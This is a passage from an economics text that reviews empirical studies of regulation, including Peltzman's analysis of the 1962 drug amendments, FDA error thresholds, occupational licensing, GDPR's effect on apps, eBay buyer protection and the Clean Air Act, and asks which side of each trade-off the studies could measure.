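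Researchers can instead test the mechanism by which a rule is supposed to prevent the disaster. Short-selling bans were meant to protect banks by holding up their share prices, and outside the United States there is no sign in the prices that they did. That counts against the bans even though nobody can observe the crises they might have prevented. For capital rules, supervisors can estimate a bank's loan losses in a severe recession and check whether its capital would cover them.

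## Product, labour and data markets: approval, licensing, privacy and buyer protection

Economists can value an ordinary purchase more easily than the prevention of a financial crisis. Prices and sales show roughly what buyers think a product is worth, so researchers can estimate the surplus lost when a rule keeps it off the market. They have done this for medicines, skilled trades and mobile apps, and several of the best-known studies conclude that the rules were too strict. Studies of refunds on eBay and of American air pollution conclude the opposite. All of these conclusions depend on which side of the trade-off the researchers could measure.

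### The 1962 drug amendments

Before 1962, an American company had to show that a new drug was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a limited time to object. Thalidomide, a sedative, then caused severe birth defects in Europe. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, recounts that an FDA medical officer kept it off the American market, but doctors still gave it to about 20,000 Americans as an experimental drug, and ten babies had deformities. Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that a drug works, removing the time limit and putting clinical tests under FDA control.

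Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether requiring proof that drugs work had benefited buyers. Money spent on a useless drug is a loss to the buyer, so both the gains and the losses in this calculation are changes in surplus.

Peltzman first estimated how many new drugs the amendments had prevented. Companies introduced 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a single formula that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. In Peltzman's model, which was fitted to the earlier period, companies develop more drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors rise. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962 without the amendments, so Peltzman attributed the whole drop to them.

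The second step was to value them. With a straight demand curve, surplus is half the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the actual price, multiplied by the quantity sold. Before the amendments, new drugs cost 1.199 times as much as older drugs for the same conditions, and the demand curve reached zero sales at 1.872 times. New drugs had an effective share of 12.59% in markets worth about $1.22 billion a year, so their yearly surplus was

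½ × (1.872 − 1.199) × 0.1259 × $1.22 billion ≈ $52 million.

After the amendments it was about $10 million. A drug stays useful for many years, and at a discount rate of 10%, losing $42 million a year forever is equivalent to losing $420 million today. Each year's missing drugs cost buyers another $420 million.

The third step was to subtract the money that the amendments saved buyers from wasting. If advertising had misled doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned from experience. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3% of their markets after one year and the same share after four, at a slightly lower price, which suggests that the waste was trivial.

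Peltzman also used the American Medical Association's published evaluations and made the most pessimistic assumption about every doubtful drug. The saving then came to $139 million for each year's drugs if doctors never learned, or $56 million if sales of the doubtful drugs kept falling as they had begun to. Fewer new drugs also weakened price competition, which cost buyers about $50 million. Peltzman compared the net loss to a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions.

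The amendments seem to have kept out good and bad drugs in much the same proportions. Peltzman estimated that waste was about a third of the surplus from new drugs both before and after 1962. The evidence is not perfectly clear, because the medical association's evaluations put 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 in the "not effective" group, against 2 of 94 from 1964–70, which suggests that the FDA was screening out some of the worst ones. But Peltzman found so little waste before 1962 that even perfect screening would not have justified losing so many other drugs.

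### Objections to Peltzman

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, point out that Peltzman's model would also attribute to the amendments the effects of other changes in the 1960s: a shortage of promising research, better and more expensive safety tests, and greater caution among companies and doctors after thalidomide. They compared the United States with Britain, which did not tighten its rules as much until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Their statistical model implies that the amendments made a new drug 2.3 times as expensive to develop.

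This may still understate the law's effect, because British companies that hoped to sell in America also had to meet American standards. But if the amendments caused only half of the decline in new drugs, Peltzman's lost surplus should be about half as large, and so should the waste avoided, since it came mostly from having fewer drugs of every kind. The net loss would therefore shrink but not become a gain.

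A more fundamental objection is that doctors' choices may not show what drugs are worth. Seidman notes that doctors choose drugs but don't pay for them, depend heavily on information from manufacturers, and can't learn much from their own patients without a controlled experiment. If so, steady sales over four years don't prove that a drug works. At hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson cited a drug that doctors often prescribed although most experts thought it should hardly ever be used. Peltzman's check against the medical association's evaluations partly answers this, but those evaluations relied on the same medical literature, which contained few good trials of older drugs.

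*The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a later reply to Peltzman, argues that this literature depends on regulation. Good trials are expensive, and if nobody enforces a standard, companies that run cheap, poor trials will outcompete those that run good ones. This is Akerlof's argument about used cars, applied to evidence. If the paper is right, a demand curve from the 1950s is a poor guide to how an unregulated drug market would perform in the long run.

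The FDA defended itself at the hearings by saying that the flow of important new drugs had stayed stable for 22 years. Peltzman replied that an unpublished version of the agency's list showed a significant drop.

### Approving a bad drug or rejecting a good one

A regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work, which exposes patients to side effects without any benefit, or it can reject or delay one that does, which leaves them with the disease. Statisticians call these mistakes Type I and Type II errors. For a trial of a given size, a stricter standard of evidence makes the first less likely and the second more likely. A larger trial reduces both but takes longer, and patients outside it have to wait.

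The usual standard for drug approval allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that has no effect, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the standard that would minimise the total damage from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones.

The logic is the same as for the cut-off in the screening example. Suppose the trial leaves a chance *q* that the drug works. Let *c*₁ be the harm to a patient from a useless drug and *c*₂ the harm from going without a useful one. Approval does expected harm of (1 − *q*)*c*₁, and rejection does *qc*₂, so the regulator should approve the drug when

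*q* > *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

Montazerhodjat and Lo took both harms from American statistics on the burden of disease, which rate loss of health from 0 (none) to 1 (death). They set *c*₁ for every drug at 0.07, the average severity of side effects from medical treatment, and *c*₂ at the severity of the disease. The third column below shows the formula's results for their figures.

| Disease | Severity | Approve if the chance that the drug works is above | Best Type I error rate |
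|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 21% | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 37% | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% |

So the same 2.5% threshold is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer, which is less severe on average because treatments already exist. The best trials for pancreatic cancer are also smaller, with about 1,000 patients in each group instead of 2,400, because each month of delay does more harm. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best threshold at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

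The exact thresholds depend on some generous assumptions. The model gives every drug a 50% chance of working before the trial. It also sets the harm from rejecting a useful drug, *c*₂, equal to the whole severity of the disease, as if the drug would have cured everyone, although the drug in the model has only a small average effect. If the drug would remove just a tenth of the harm from pancreatic cancer, *c*₂ falls from 0.71 to 0.07. Assuming that only one candidate drug in ten works has almost the same effect. In the model, a kind of viral pneumonia with a severity of 0.07 and a similarly small number of patients has a best error rate of 4.5%, so the standard for pancreatic cancer might be only slightly too strict. The result that strictness should fall as the disease gets worse is much more reliable than any of the percentages, as long as drugs for different diseases have similar side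 effects and chances of success.

### Faster review after 1992

The regulator learns nothing about a drug from some delays in approving it. Several FDA employees told Seidman that one official, who distrusted whatever drug companies said, had the power to block new cardiovascular drugs. The agency approved none between 1968 and 1972. Removing such a bottleneck can bring good drugs to patients sooner without lowering the standard of evidence.

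From 1992, the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts had companies pay fees to the FDA in exchange for quicker decisions. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that the surplus from earlier access was equivalent to 180,000–310,000 life-years. They estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later taken off the market for safety reasons caused a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years, which they call an extreme upper bound.

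Philipson and Sun (2007) report in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* that faster review raised surplus by $18–31 billion, while the loss of safety cost at most $5.6–16.6 billion. The smallest gain still exceeds the largest loss, but by only $1.4 billion.

Both studies put a figure on safety, which Peltzman's 1973 article left out, but they measure gains and harms differently. The gain in life-years is converted from a money value, not counted from patients who lived longer. The safety figure is based on withdrawn drugs, so it could miss harm from drugs that stayed on sale with unrecognised risks. For the withdrawn drugs, it probably overstates the harm from faster review, because some of them would have passed a slower review too.

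Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, adds two newer cases. After the FDA made it easier to sell generic drugs in 2017, more companies entered the market and prices fell. Easier copying discourages the invention of new drugs, but Mulligan finds that buyers gained more from competition than they lost from reduced innovation. The accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had even larger net benefits, because it helped the wider economy as well as patients. Mulligan also argues that an analysis should consider what patients do while they wait for approval, since many turn to treatments outside the FDA's control. These may be neither safe nor effective, so banning an unproven drug doesn't remove all the risk.

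### Occupational licences

Licensing restricts who may do a job, usually by requiring training, an exam and a fee. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied occupations that some states license and others don't. In their model, licensing raises prices by keeping some workers out, but it can also improve the quality of the work, which raises what customers will pay.

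They found that licensing increased wages and hours but reduced employment. Customers valued licensed work more, but the added value offset only 80% of the price increase. Higher wages offset only 60% of workers' licensing costs. In total, licensing destroyed 12% of the surplus from the occupation, with workers bearing 70% of the loss and consumers 30%.

These figures apply only to occupations that some states license and others don't. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Negative Value of a Job License* notes that they provide little information about medicine and law, which every state licenses. States probably agree on licensing these professions because the case for it is strongest there.

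Quality is easier to check on an online platform, where customers leave ratings. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a large American home-improvement platform. The data cover more than a million requests posted in 2015, according to JLC's *Research*, an article for the building trade. Customers responded more to a professional's reviews than to a licence that the platform had verified. States and occupations with stricter licensing had less competition and higher prices, but customers there gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the platform again.

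Judged by ratings alone, the stricter licensing rules are a dominated policy. But a customer can rate an electrician's punctuality and tidiness without knowing whether the wiring is safe. A fault may cause a fire five years later, perhaps in the flat next door. Kleiner and Soltas's measure has the same gap, because customers won't pay more for safety they can't perceive. Licensing is a plausible remedy for these hidden dangers, so the study gives a good reason to drop licences for painters but a weaker one to drop them for electricians.

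### Apps under the European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018, requires app developers to get permission before they use personal data for purposes such as targeted advertising. Users can also see, correct and erase the data a developer holds about them.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of which apps people use and when developers find it worthwhile to create new ones, they estimate that the GDPR lowers both app use and consumer surplus by about a third in the long run.

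Losing an app that nobody opens reduces surplus very little. The apps that developers never made matter more, because a few of them might have become popular. Researchers can't observe these apps and have to predict them with a model, as with Peltzman's missing drugs.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The fall in the number of apps is a change over time in one store, so anything else that happened there in spring 2018, such as Google removing old or low-quality apps, could look like an effect of the law. Grabowski and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing the United States with Britain. Apps that the GDPR could not have affected are harder to find, because many developers sell the same app worldwide.

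NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, which summarises the same study, reports that European apps also became less intrusive. Janßen and colleagues do not put a value on this, and their conclusion refers to the costs "whatever the privacy benefits". If apps had produced a surplus of 100 before the law and 67 after it, the extra privacy would have to be worth at least 33 to justify the loss, or about half as much as all the other benefits people get from the remaining apps.

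Whether privacy is worth that much depends partly on what users knew. Someone who installs a free torch app without realising that it records their location overestimates what the app is worth to them. Surplus calculated from such choices is too high, and so is the estimated loss when the app disappears. An app that copies a user's address book also harms people who never installed it, and estimates of app users' demand cannot include that harm.

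### Buyer protection on eBay and Eachnet

eBay, the online marketplace, had long given a badge to sellers with good records. It then added buyer protection, a guarantee that covers buyers when a purchase goes wrong. Hui and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, used eBay's data to estimate what the guarantee added. It made the market more efficient in two ways, because sellers improved their quality and bad sellers left at a higher rate. Buyers also paid less extra for the badge, presumably because a refund made it less risky to buy from a seller without one. By these estimates, buyer protection raised total welfare.

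In the hidden defect example, the dishonest seller earned 2 on a good that cost 6 to supply. If the seller has to refund the price of 8 and can't resell the defective good, that profit becomes a loss of 6. The refund is a transfer, and honest sellers rarely have to pay one, so the rule discourages bad trades without adding a charge to good ones. Truth warrants work on the same principle, except that the seller chooses whether to put money at risk.

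Buyer protection can also backfire. In a model by Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013), buyers who expect compensation take less care in choosing sellers. This attracts more dishonest sellers and encourages those already in the market to cheat more often, so trust falls and the market may shrink. Data from the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese equivalent of eBay, were consistent with this, since buyers rated sellers less favourably when protection was stronger.

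The effect of a buyer guarantee probably depends on who pays for it. If a seller who cheats has to repay the buyer, cheating loses money. If the platform pays and can't recover the money, the seller keeps the profit and buyers become less careful. The platform also has to identify buyers' false claims, or dishonest buyers will exploit honest sellers.

### The Clean Air Act

Air pollution is a textbook case of outside harm. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and in 2011 the EPA published a study of the effects through 2020. *Valuing the Clean Air Act* (Holladay, 2011) explains that the study first estimates how polluters respond to the rules, then how much this reduces pollution, and then what the reduction is worth.

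EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020* (2011) puts the benefits of the 1990 amendments at more than 30 times the costs. For 2020, the EPA projected almost $2 trillion in benefits against $65 billion in direct costs. It expected the amendments to prevent over 230,000 early deaths that year. About 85% of the benefits came from fewer deaths from particles in the air.

The result depends much less on the dollar value placed on a life than the 85% suggests. That value works out to roughly $7 million for each early death prevented, but the amendments would break even at about $280,000, even with no other benefits. Excluding deaths from particles, the remaining 15% of the benefits is worth about $300 billion, more than four times the direct costs. To show that the amendments were not worthwhile, a critic would have to dispute the medical evidence as a whole or find very large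 costs that the study missed.

The estimate probably leaves out some costs. "Direct costs" cover what companies and others spend to comply, but surplus is also lost when a factory closes or a product becomes too expensive. The EPA was also assessing a law it administers, and it published its projections for 2020 nine years in advance. But any resulting errors would have to be enormous to close a gap of 30 to 1.

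The ratio does not show that every rule under the Act was worthwhile. As in Stigler's example of the Secret Service, totals can't show whether the last step was worth its cost or whether another would have been.

### Which side gets measured

These studies measure what gets recorded, such as prices, wages, new drugs and app downloads, but nobody records a fire that a competent electrician prevented. Studies of rules that restrict entry to a market therefore tend to measure lost surplus well but prevented harm badly, which biases them towards finding that the rule is too strict. The Clean Air Act study has the opposite bias, because it uses medical research to estimate the harm prevented but counts only the most visible part of the cost.

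A useful check is to ask how large the neglected side would have to be to reverse the verdict:

| Rule | Side measured better | Mostly missing | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 drug amendments | Surplus from new drugs | Harm from unsafe drugs | Safety gains of $250–500 million a year, in 1970 dollars |
| Faster drug review | Value of earlier access | Harm from drugs that stayed on sale | Total harm above $18–31 billion |
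| State licences | Prices, wages and employment | Dangers that customers can't see | Hidden benefits above 12% of the occupation's surplus |
| GDPR | Number and use of apps | Value of privacy | Privacy worth a third of the earlier surplus from apps |
| Clean Air Act | Deaths prevented | Indirect costs | Total costs about 30 times the direct costs |

The conclusion about the Clean Air Act is the hardest to overturn, and the one about state licences is probably the easiest. Preventing a few serious accidents could be worth 12% of the surplus in a dangerous trade, but is unlikely to be in hairdressing. For the GDPR, the table shows only how much is at stake, because nobody has a reliable estimate of what the extra privacy is worth.

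eBay is easier to judge because the person whom the rule protects is also a customer. A buyer who gets a broken phone finds out within days and can complain, ask for a refund or stop buying, so both the harm and the lost trade show up in the platform's own records. The measurement gets worse as harm becomes slower, rarer or more likely to fall on outsiders, as it does for bank crises.

Drug regulators have good reason to be stricter than patients would want, even if the studies that find them too strict leave out some of the harm they prevent. Someone who suffers from a drug's side effects can testify in Congress, but a patient who dies while a useful drug awaits approval seldom knows that it exists. Seidman quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, as saying that there had been too many hearings on approvals to count, but that the agency could not find one about its failure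 to approve a drug.
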